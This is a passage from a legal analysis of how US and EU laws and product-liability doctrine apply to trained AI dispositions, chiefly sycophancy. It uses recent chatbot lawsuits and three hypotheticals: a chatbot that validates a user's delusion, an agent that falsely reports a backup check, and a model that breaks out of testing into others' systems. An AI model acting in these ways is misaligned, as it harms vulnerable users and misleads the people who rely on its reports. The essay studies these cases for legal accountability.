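A trained disposition can fall under this law if it affects such a decision. Suppose a loan officer tells an AI system that an applicant "seemed evasive" and asks for a risk score. A sycophantic model might echo the officer's impression and give a worse score than the file supports. If the bank then refuses the loan, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the AI's role in it. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a review by a trained person who does not simply default to the AI's output,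 though the bank only has to offer this review to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The applicant may then get the loan, but the law does not require anyone to identify or correct the model's sycophancy.

Colorado does place some duties on developers that apply without proof of intent. A developer has to tell deployers what the system is for, what categories of data it was trained on, what its known limitations and risks are, and when a material update changes it. These disclosures go further than those in a16z's federal proposal, which leave out limitations. But Colorado's duty covers only known limitations and risks, so a developer that looks for fewer faults will have fewer to disclose. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so an honest list of the update's known limitations might well have left it out.

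Many companies that train general-purpose models will not have even these duties. The law does not count a company as a developer if someone else builds its component into a decision tool without the company's actual knowledge. It also excludes a chatbot that answers questions or makes recommendations, provided that nobody intends or markets it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. The law therefore does not help the man in the flattery case. The legislators were writing about loans and jobs, so this is hardly a drafting error, but it shows how little a rule of this type can apply to chatbots.

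### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some practices and sets extra requirements for "high-risk" uses. The bans have applied since February 2025.

Dean Ball discusses one of them in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, written when OpenAI first showed GPT-4o in May 2024. During the demonstration, a researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and asked the model to guess his emotional state. Article 5(1)(f) of the Act prohibits AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The same request could therefore be lawful at home and unlawful in a classroom. Ball thought this absurd, since a person may lawfully read a face in either place. Whether the ban applies depends on where the model is used, not on how OpenAI trained it.

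Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, comes much closer to covering the flattery case. It applies to anyone who places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so it can bind the company that built the chatbot. The ban covers systems that deploy subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour. The distortion must impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

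The word "effect" seems to make the developer's aims irrelevant, but "purposefully" seems to make them matter. The two words can be reconciled in more than one way.

On a narrow reading, someone must have chosen the manipulative technique on purpose, but need not have wanted the result. A shop that programs its chatbot to invent deadlines would be covered even if it never thought about how badly a customer might be hurt. This reading gives both words a meaning, and it excludes a chatbot that picked up flattery by accident.

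On a wider reading, "purposefully" describes how the technique works. The Act's wording gives this reading some support, because it refers to a system that "deploys" the techniques and does not say that a person must have selected them. A model that has learned to keep people talking by agreeing with them could then count as using such a technique. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the provider or deployer need not intend to cause significant harm. This adds only limited support, because the recital deals only with intent to harm, and a company can intend to manipulate someone without intending to harm him.

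The wider reading fits the purpose of the ban better, since the victim suffers the same distortion either way. But it needs some limit, or every chatbot that sometimes flatters a user into a bad decision would be prohibited. A developer's lawyer would certainly argue this, and a court might prefer the narrow reading for this reason alone.

The rules for high-risk categories, by contrast, apply regardless of intent. The categories cover uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections, along with AI in the safety parts of certain regulated products. They do not include companion chatbots. The use triggers the rules, but many of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider has to manage risks, document the system and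 design it so that people can oversee it. The Act's timetable has also slipped, and Goodwin mentions a May 2026 political agreement to delay implementation.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates chatbots that people talk to for companionship. It binds the "operator", meaning whoever makes the platform available to a user in the state. OpenAI is both operator and developer when it offers ChatGPT itself, but if a small firm builds a companion app on another company's model, the duty falls on the small firm.

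A companion chatbot is one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition could cover a general assistant with a memory, whatever its maker intended. It excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, so it probably doesn't cover the agent in the deceiving-agent case.

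The law has several advantages over the Texas Act. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Liability doesn't depend on the operator's intent, and an injured user can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

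But the law contains nothing on flattery or delusions, which are the main problem in the flattery case. If the man talks only about coded messages from his colleagues, the chatbot can agree with him for weeks while the operator complies fully. If he begins to talk about suicide, the duty to refer him applies, but perhaps too late to help much.

Legislators have since begun to address flattery itself, mainly to protect children. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, amends the 2025 law and adds a chapter on children's safety. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans, and that even OpenAI supported it.

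The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in late June. That version called a response sycophantic if it validated the user's preferences or desires for the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It would have required operators to prevent "excessively" sycophantic responses to children, meaning ones likely to substantially impair the child's autonomy or choices. Because of the words "or effect", a response could meet the definition without proof of intent. Experiments like Cheng and colleagues', in which flattered users were more willing to return, could prove such an effect. Intent still mattered to the maximum penalty, which was $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

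Adults may benefit indirectly from protections for minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that New York's governor also signed a law in October 2026 that restricts twelve kinds of companion feature for under-18s, including flattery. So a use-based rule can forbid the display of a specific trained disposition. But an operator that did not train the model can only change the instructions, filter the answers or find another supplier.

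### The rules against the three cases

The table applies the main rules to the three cases described in the opening section. A "no" means the rule does not reach the trained behaviour, even if it binds the same company in another way.

| Rule | Flattery case | Deceiving-agent case | Test-escape case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149, in force | No. Nobody aimed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. | No. A false report about a backup is outside the ban. | No. Nobody aimed to encourage a crime, and the Act bars penalties for systems not yet deployed. |
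| Texas HB 1709, decision rules, never enacted | No. The chatbot did not affect access to a job or service. | No. The agent made no decision about a person. | No. The model made no decision about a person. |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | No. The conversation led to no decision in a listed field. | No. Backing up records is not a consequential decision. | No. The test led to no decision about a consumer. |
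| EU Article 5(1)(a), in force | Possibly. The effect may be present, but "purposefully" is open to dispute. | Unlikely. The report deceived the company, but a skipped check is a weak example of purposeful manipulation. | No. The model broke into a computer and manipulated nobody. |
| EU high-risk uses, delayed | No. Companionship is not on the list. | Usually no. The answer could change if the agent were a safety component of, say, a power grid. | No. The developer was not supplying the model for a listed use. |
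| California SB 243, in force | Partly. The operator needs a self-harm protocol, but the chatbot may still flatter. | No. The law excludes bots used only for business operations. | No. Nobody had made a companion chatbot available. |

The laws fail for different reasons, so they would need different changes. Texas could reach the flattery case only by changing the required mental state and widening the list of harms. In Colorado, the mental state is no obstacle, but the legislature would need a new trigger.

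### Replies in defence of use-based rules

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best scholarly case for having a use trigger the rule. One general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen tenants, and each use carries different risks. A rule covering all of them can target little except technical features such as model size, which are poor proxies for harm, so it ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues also argue that testing a base model apart from its uses cannot adequately reveal concrete harms.

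This is convincing for tenant screening, where the harm depends on who is applying and what the landlord does with the score. It is less convincing for sycophancy, which Cheng and colleagues found in models from several developers. It also doesn't support exempting developers, since Wang, Barocas and colleagues want rules to cover the "entire risk chain" of a use, and the company that trained the model is part of that chain.

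#### Offering a chatbot is itself a use

A supporter of use-based rules can argue that a developer uses its model when it offers a chatbot to the public, so these rules already bind the developer. The statutes partly support this. California's law defines the operator as whoever makes the platform available, and the EU's ban begins with placing a system on the market. Howard's idea of deployment is broader, since it includes a company privately running its own model.

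The reply works when one company trains the model and runs the product, but if the developer sells access to a separate deployer, it fails unless the statute also covers suppliers. The test-escape case is harder. Texas defines a developer by reference to systems provided in the state, and its bar on penalties before deployment would probably defeat the claim, though the Act never defines "deploy". A court could get past that bar by adopting Howard's definition of the word, but it would still find no intent to encourage crime.

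If selling a chatbot counts as a use, Perault's contrast between regulating use and regulating development becomes much weaker. A rule about that use is in substance a rule about a product and its design, and the developer would have to change the training to comply.

#### Consumer-protection law binds developers too

Perault's case for use-based regulation relies heavily on existing law, including statutes against unfair and deceptive trade practices. These statutes bind any company that sells to the public, including one that trains models. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, does not have to prove intent.

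This is the strongest reply, because a man in distress can hardly avoid a tendency he cannot detect. Attorneys general from 42 states made a similar argument in a letter to several major developers. The letter, quoted by the Assembly Committee, called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine people's choices.

California's privacy code defines a dark pattern as a "user interface" designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of impairing choice. A letter from prosecutors is not a ruling, so a court would still have to decide whether the interface includes the chatbot's own words or only the buttons and menus around them. The developer would also argue that people like agreeable answers, and Cheng and colleagues' participants did rate the flattering replies as better. In the deceiving-agent case, the victim is a business, which some consumer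 statutes do not protect. The business's best argument might be that the developer advertised an agent that checks its own work.

These laws also fit Ball's category of conduct-level regulation better than they fit use-based regulation. In the article on GPT-4o, Ball favours laws that apply to fraud or theft regardless of the technology used, and warns against confusing them with rules for each application of AI. If consumer-protection law applies to a flattering chatbot, that is because it applies to sellers generally. This is a good reason to keep such laws strong, but it does not show that a statute like Colorado's covers the problem.

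#### Deployers can press duties upstream by contract

If the law holds deployers responsible, they can demand better models from their suppliers. A bank might insist on test results for sycophancy, notice before any update, and a right to go back to the earlier version. Many industries use contract terms like these for parts that the buyer cannot make, and a contract can be more precise than a statute.

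Whether a deployer can get these terms depends on its bargaining power. A large bank may get them, while a three-person company with a companion app will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. A deployer that downloads free model weights may have nobody to negotiate with. In the flattery case, if the developer runs the chatbot itself, there is no separate deployer to bargain.

The deployer also needs to know what to ask for. Before April 2025, few buyers would have thought to demand a test for sycophancy. Colorado's legislators required developers to disclose known limitations, evidently because they did not trust contracts to secure even that. They also voided some contracts in which one party indemnifies the other for the other's part in discrimination.

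### Asking a deployer to certify what it cannot inspect

Reading a use-based rule carelessly can make things worse. Suppose a small credit union uses an AI system to screen loans, and an official thinks the law makes the credit union responsible for everything about the system. The official sends the credit union a form asking it to certify that the model "does not deceive or flatter".

The credit union can learn a good deal by testing. It could rerun 500 old applications, with and without a loan officer's opinion attached, and see whether the scores follow the opinion. But it cannot examine the reward signals or the training data, or rule out behaviour that its test cases do not bring out. It will probably sign a certificate with wording copied from the developer's brochure. The official then has a certificate that proves nothing and less reason to question the developer. If the model later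 turns out to adjust its scores to match loan officers' opinions, the credit union has made a false statement about something only the developer could have known.

Colorado's law mostly avoids this problem. A deployer has to disclose details such as the developer's name and the sources of personal data only to the extent that the developer gives it the necessary information. But a developer that never looked for a fault has nothing to pass on, so the applicant isn't told about it.

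A better form would have the credit union report what it can observe, such as which version of the model it used, what tests it ran on its own cases and how often a human reviewer overturned the result. Colorado already requires developers to keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years, and a deployer's records may include them. An investigator could use those records to identify which model to rerun, but the law does not expressly require anyone to keep a working copy of it.

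## Establish that the model is a product

Where no statute covers a disposition that a model acquired in training, an injured person can still sue in tort. The most useful claim is often strict product liability, because the claimant must prove that a product was defective and caused the injury but, at least in principle, not that its maker was careless. This claim applies only to products. Someone who sharpens saws for a living provides a service, so they owe damages only if their work is careless.

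If a chatbot is more like the sharpening, the strict liability claim fails before anyone looks at the training. AI companies also have two defences that could end a case just as early. One is that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment protects. The other is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide.

### Software as a service

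American judges often start from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Its third edition defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count as products when the way people distribute and use them is similar enough to the way they distribute and use tangible personal property.

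Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts that Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, relied on the fact that software is not tangible in the best-known chatbot case. A chatbot also resembles a service in that the customer pays for access but never gets a copy, the company can change the model overnight, and the chatbot writes each answer for one person.

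Electricity is a difficult example for the defendants because, like a model's output, it arrives over a wire from equipment the customer never sees. A developer also doesn't tailor its model to each customer, as an accountant tailors advice. Millions of people use the same weights, so one mistake in training can affect all of them.

The European Union's new product liability directive settles the question by defining software as a product. American courts have reached different results on whether apps are products. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff had been hit by a driver who was allegedly distracted by the app. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", but left open the status of features such as its recommendation algorithm.

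### Mushrooms and risk scores

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The court worried that strict liability would make authors and publishers afraid to share ideas.

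The judges had to explain why earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. They reasoned that a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was like a book on how to use a compass. They added that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. This remark did not affect the outcome of the case, but it allows both sides to cite *Winter* today. A chatbot answering questions about mushrooms resembles the guide, while an agent that copies a company's files is closer to the compass.

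*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned a risk assessment algorithm, developed by a charitable foundation, that New Jersey courts used to help judges decide whom to release before trial. A man released after such an assessment allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son a few days later. She sued the foundation under the state's product liability statute. The Third Circuit ruled against her because the foundation had not distributed the assessment commercially and because the assessment was information and guidance, which the court treated like ideas.

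The first reason doesn't help a company that sells its chatbot. The second might, but the decision is non-precedential, and the risk score in that case could cause harm only through a judge's decision. In the flattery case, the chatbot's replies go directly to the man they may injure.

### Section 230 and design

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

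In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit limited this protection. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. Three young people died when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Their parents sued for negligent design. The court let the claim go ahead because it concerned the filter Snap had built, and Snap could have removed the filter without editing anyone's messages. The court did not decide whether Snapchat was a product or whether the filter was a bad design.

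A federal judge in California took this further in 2023, in a large group of suits that accused social media companies of addicting children. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge declined to treat whole platforms as products and instead asked whether each disputed function was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression. The judge treated parental controls as products, since physical products have child locks too. But Section 230 barred claims about algorithms that promote addictive use, because those algorithms arrange other people's posts.

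A chatbot has no such posts to arrange. In the flattery case, the man supplied the idea of coded messages, but the agreement and praise that harmed him came from the chatbot. A developer would need a very broad reading of "provided by another" to argue that the phrase covers these replies because its model only recombines text that other people wrote. The defence is stronger when a user asks for the harmful content and supplies the raw material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (Miller, 2026) describes a suit against xAI that could test the defence on such facts.

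Even where Section 230 applies, it may now give companies less protection in practice. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, who criticised the ruling on Techdirt, argues that the law was valuable mainly because it got bogus cases thrown out as early as possible.

The two defences also conflict, because a developer that calls the output its own expression can hardly say that someone else provided it. And speakers can be liable for what they say. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim, which doesn't require a product, over statements by Google's Bard chatbot.

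### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, where people talk with fictional characters. He became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

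The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge takes the claimant's factual allegations as true and asks whether they would make a valid claim, so Garcia did not yet have to prove anything.

Conway separated the complaint's allegations about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from its allegations about design. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The conversations may have been what harmed the boy, but according to Garcia, the design defects had made them possible.

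Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, without explaining why, in Conway's phrase, "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that free speech law might treat an algorithm differently if it just shows each user whatever it predicts he will like. Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it was unprotected, so the company could raise the argument again later.

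Garcia's negligence claim required a duty of care. A duty to prevent suicide usually arises from custody of the person, as in a hospital, and the defendants did not have custody. But Florida law also imposes a duty on those who create a foreseeable risk and can control it. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to show such a duty, because the defendants had released the app to the public and allegedly knew its dangers.

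Google objected that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially helped build it into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Conway said that using similar technology published by Google would not be enough, but that these allegations went further. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing.

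The ruling on Google may matter more for trained dispositions than the better-known phrase about "ideas or expressions". The alleged defect was the human-like character of the language model itself, much of which comes from training. So one judge has accepted, at least for the purposes of a complaint, that a property of a model can make the finished product defective. A developer that supplies a model to a separate deployer is in a position similar to Google's alleged one.

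Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others proceed, including failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She later refused to certify an immediate appeal. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her order, as *The Listener's First Amendment* notes. The article also interprets the order as letting a product theory proceed without holding that Character.AI is a product. Conway's wording was firmer than that, but her order relied on untested allegations and does not bind other courts.

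### The orders of 2026

The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026, JCCP 5431) is a coordinated proceeding of twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, over the death of Adam Raine. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers who asked for coordination described eight of the suits, five of which involve deaths. The alleged design defects include ChatGPT's memory, its human mannerisms, its constant availability and its "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions".

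On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy found the cases complex and suitable for coordination. He paused them, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordination trial judge was assigned. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product, despite the proceeding's title. OpenAI supported coordination but calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings.

If a court agrees with this description, a strict liability claim would fail, and a claim for negligent product design could fail too, as one did in *Jacobs*. But ordinary negligence and consumer-protection claims do not require a product, and a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 over the design of their platforms. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes too far in predicting that the description will be "dispositive" if a court accepts it.

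The federal murder-suicide case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, resembles the flattery case. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT spent months confirming his belief that his family was spying on him, before he killed his mother and himself. The mother's estate has a separate suit in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the federal suit, because the state case might not resolve it. He also did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

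In May 2026 Google asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The motion shows only what Google argues.

The table separates rulings on the pleadings, in which the judge assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true, from summary judgments, in which the judge decides without a trial after the parties have had a chance to gather evidence.

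| Decision | Stage | Ruling on product status |
|---|---|---|
| *Winter* (1991) | Summary judgment | The ideas in a book are not a product. |
| *Rodgers* (2020) | Pleadings | A risk assessment for judges is not a product. |
| *Lemmon* (2021) | Pleadings | None. Section 230 did not bar the design claim. |
| *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022) | Summary judgment | The app is a product. |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023) | Pleadings | Facebook as a whole is more like a service. |
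| Federal social media cases (2023) | Pleadings | The answer depends on the feature. |
| *Garcia* (2025) | Pleadings | The app is a product so far as the claim concerns its design. |
| JCCP 5431 (February 2026) | Coordination | None. |
| *Lyons* (April 2026) | Request to pause or dismiss | None. |

None of these is a finding after trial that a chatbot was a defective product.

### Where sycophancy falls

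Sycophancy is hard to place on Conway's line because it appears only in words. Unlike the lack of an age check, which doesn't depend on what users type into an app, it can't be demonstrated without quoting a reply.

The claimant's best precedent is the treatment of mannerisms in *Garcia*. Like sycophancy, stuttering and "Uhm" appear only as text, yet Conway listed them with the design complaints. Sycophancy also resembles these mannerisms in recurring across conversations, whatever the topic. A sycophantic model may praise a bad poem or a rash business plan as readily as a delusion, and Cheng and colleagues measured this tendency as a rate. A lawyer can test a draft complaint by changing the subject from the coded messages to the man's poem. If the complaint still makes sense, it is aimed at the tendency, but if it depends on the messages, a judge will probably see it as an objection to content.

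This test can't settle the matter, though. Imagine a newspaper astrologer who tells every reader each week that they are right about everything. The tendency is general and easy to measure, but each column is still speech, and nobody could sue over the astrologer's "design". A commentary on *Garcia* from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) similarly objects that, whatever the claimant calls it, the case is about whether a chatbot's words caused harm.

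The astrologer, unlike an AI developer, chose the words. But Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that developers also make protected choices when they select training data and set training objectives. This argument fits a company that deliberately trains a model to be blunt or devout, but it fits GPT-4o badly because OpenAI treated the model's sycophancy as a mistake. A developer that defends flattery as an editorial choice also has to admit choosing it, which would help the claimant prove that the flattery was part of the design. Barrett's doubt applies here as well, since a model trained on thumbs-up ratings comes close to giving each user whatever that user will like.

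Barthold also argues that listeners have a right to receive information whatever its source, and this argument is harder to answer. Some adults want an agreeable chatbot. Developers who fear damages over models that agree too much might also change what those models tell people about politics or religion. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a warning that, if chatbot output were unprotected, a government could allow only output that recognises two genders. The established exceptions to free speech don't help the claimant much either. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity, and ordinary flattery is none of these.

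A well-drafted sycophancy claim should therefore survive a motion to dismiss before a judge who follows *Garcia*, but it would be vulnerable on appeal. Claimants' lawyers can reduce that risk by adding complaints about memory or missing age checks, as they have done in California and Florida. But if they win on those features alone, the developer could add an age check and leave the training unchanged.

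It is easier to show that the model is a product in the deceiving-agent case. The agent's false report is made of words, but it works like a fuel gauge that reads full when the tank is empty, and few people would call a gauge reading an idea. The remark about software in *Winter* also fits an agent that was supposed to check a backup and didn't. But product liability generally does not compensate purely financial loss, so the company may have to rely on its contract.

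In the test-escape case, the developer had not yet distributed the model. The Restatement's definition requires commercial distribution, so a strict liability claim would probably fail even if the judge regarded software as a product. The stranger whose systems the model broke into would have to sue for negligence or some other tort.

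## Decide whether the disposition is a defect

Even if a court accepts that the chatbot is a product, the man in the flattery case must show that it was defective. A product can hurt people without being defective. For example, a saw that cuts wood well will also cut fingers. Courts have several tests for a defect, and the choice of test can decide the case because the tests differ in what the injured person must prove and whether the developer may argue that a safer model would have cost too much.

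### What an ordinary user expects

The Supreme Court of California set out the state's tests for a design defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting timber on a steep slope with a high-lift loader, a machine like a tall forklift. When the load seemed to tip, he jumped off, and a falling piece of timber hit him. His expert testified that the loader needed outriggers, arms that extend from a machine to steady it. The maker blamed Barker for using the loader on a slope.

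The trial judge told the jurors to decide whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the maker. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that a design is defective under the consumer-expectations test if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in another foreseeable way. A product that passes this test is still defective under the risk-utility test if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits.

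The consumer-expectations test helps injured people because they don't have to explain how the product works. In a 1982 case, a passenger fell from her seat when a bus turned sharply. Photographs showing that she had no grab bar within easy reach were enough to get her claim to a jury, because jurors know what buses are like.

In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the test to cases of this sort. Terri Soule broke both ankles when a collision tore a front wheel of her Camaro loose and drove it into the floor under her feet. The court reasoned that ordinary drivers have no idea how a wheel bracket should behave in such a crash, so the jury should have been told only to weigh risks and benefits. It upheld her $1.65 million award because it thought the wrong instruction had not affected the verdict. But where common experience supplies an answer, the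 maker may not defend the design with expert evidence of its benefits.

The parents of Adam Raine plead both tests in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025). They describe an expectation that a chatbot will not become a child's trusted confidant and then encourage him to harm himself. Jurors can share that expectation without knowing anything about training.

The man in the flattery case could say that nobody expects an assistant to spend weeks agreeing that his colleagues send him coded messages. The developer would answer that the right reply to a delusion is a clinical question, since blunt contradiction might drive the man away from the only source of advice he trusts. That is a fair point about the best reply, but the test sets only a minimum, and weeks of praise for a delusion surely fall below it. A single mild agreement would be closer to the wheel bracket in Soule.

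Expectations can also fall. If everybody learns that chatbots flatter, a developer could argue that its flattering chatbot is as safe as people expect. The court in *Barker* anticipated this argument and kept a second test, partly so that the public's low opinion of a dangerous product would not reduce the maker's responsibility.

### Risks, benefits and the alternative design

Under the risk-utility test, a California jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The court put this burden on the maker because the maker has most of the technical evidence. It also told juries to judge the product, not the maker's conduct,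 and to do so with hindsight, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

The Restatement's third edition is harder on claimants. Under section 2(b), which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant normally has to prove that the alternative existed. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, defend this as the majority rule among American courts for most, though not all, design claims. They drafted the provision, so they are not neutral, but Texas also requires a safer alternative. Pennsylvania's highest court declined to adopt the Restatement's version.

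*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that design claims have become more like negligence claims, because the argument is again about whether the maker's choice was reasonable. In many states, strict liability for design is therefore not very strict.

### What could count as an alternative

An earlier version of the model is the easiest alternative to prove, because it existed and people used it. In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in June 2026, Kristie Carrier alleges that ChatGPT at first responded appropriately when her daughter Alice wrote about suicidal thoughts, urging her to contact a helpline and someone she trusted. Carrier blames later updates for a change in the replies. If the old version's replies were better, OpenAI can hardly argue that a safer chatbot was impossible. But it can argue that the old version was worse at other things, which the jury would also have to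 weigh.

Another alternative is the same model trained with a different reward. In the flattery case, the claimant could propose leaving out a thumbs-up signal like the one OpenAI blamed for the flattery in its GPT-4o update. This would address the source of the disposition, but it is hard to prove. The claimant cannot retrain a commercial model, so he will need the developer's own experiments or smaller ones by outside researchers, which the developer will call unrepresentative.

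A filter is easier to test because it operates outside the model. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm and that nothing ever ended the conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted books. That suggests it was technically possible to end the conversation. However, a filter that detects talk of suicide would not react to talk of coded messages. A filter can also do harm if it cuts off someone who has nobody else to talk to. The loader's maker made a similar argument about seat belts, which it said would have made it harder to escape in an emergency.

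Delaying the release is the weakest candidate. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. The shortened testing may be good evidence of negligence, but a delay is something a company does, not a feature of its product. The same model released three months later would be just as dangerous. A claimant who relies on delay has to show what the extra testing would have found and how the developer would have changed the model in response.

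### The flattery case in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 20,000 of them talk to it about a delusion each year. The version on the market persistently validates the delusion in 12 per cent of these cases. A version trained without the thumbs-up signal would do so in 3 per cent. The number of people it would spare each year is:

20,000 × (0.12 − 0.03) = 1,800

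Suppose that 1 in 100 of these people would have suffered a serious injury because of the validation, and that such an injury costs $2 million on average. The expected harm avoided each year is:

1,800 × 0.01 × $2 million = $36 million

The alternative costs $6 million a year in extra training and testing. It is also slightly less pleasant to use, a loss worth $1 to each user, or $10 million in all. The total cost is $16 million, less than half the harm avoided, so the design is defective. The table shows how changing one assumption can reverse this conclusion.

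| Alternative and assumption | Injuries avoided a year | Harm avoided | Added cost | Defective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thumbs-up signal, as above | 18 | $36 million | $16 million | Yes |
| Same, but validation injures only 1 in 400 | 4.5 | $9 million | $16 million | No |
| Same as the first row, but each user loses $5 | 18 | $36 million | $56 million | No |
| Filter for conversations about delusions | 9 | $18 million | $8 million | Yes |

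The break-even point for the first alternative is an injury rate of about 1 in 225. The filter prevents only half as many injuries as the new training, but it leaves everyone else's conversations unchanged, so it passes the test even if ordinary users would hate a blunter chatbot. A claimant needs only one good alternative, so the developer does not win by showing that retraining would have been too burdensome.

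Nobody knows the injury rate, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments cannot establish it. Suppose the experts can say only that it is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 400. In California, once the man has shown that the design caused his injury, this uncertainty counts against the developer. Under the Restatement it counts against the man, so the same evidence could win his case in California and lose it in Texas.

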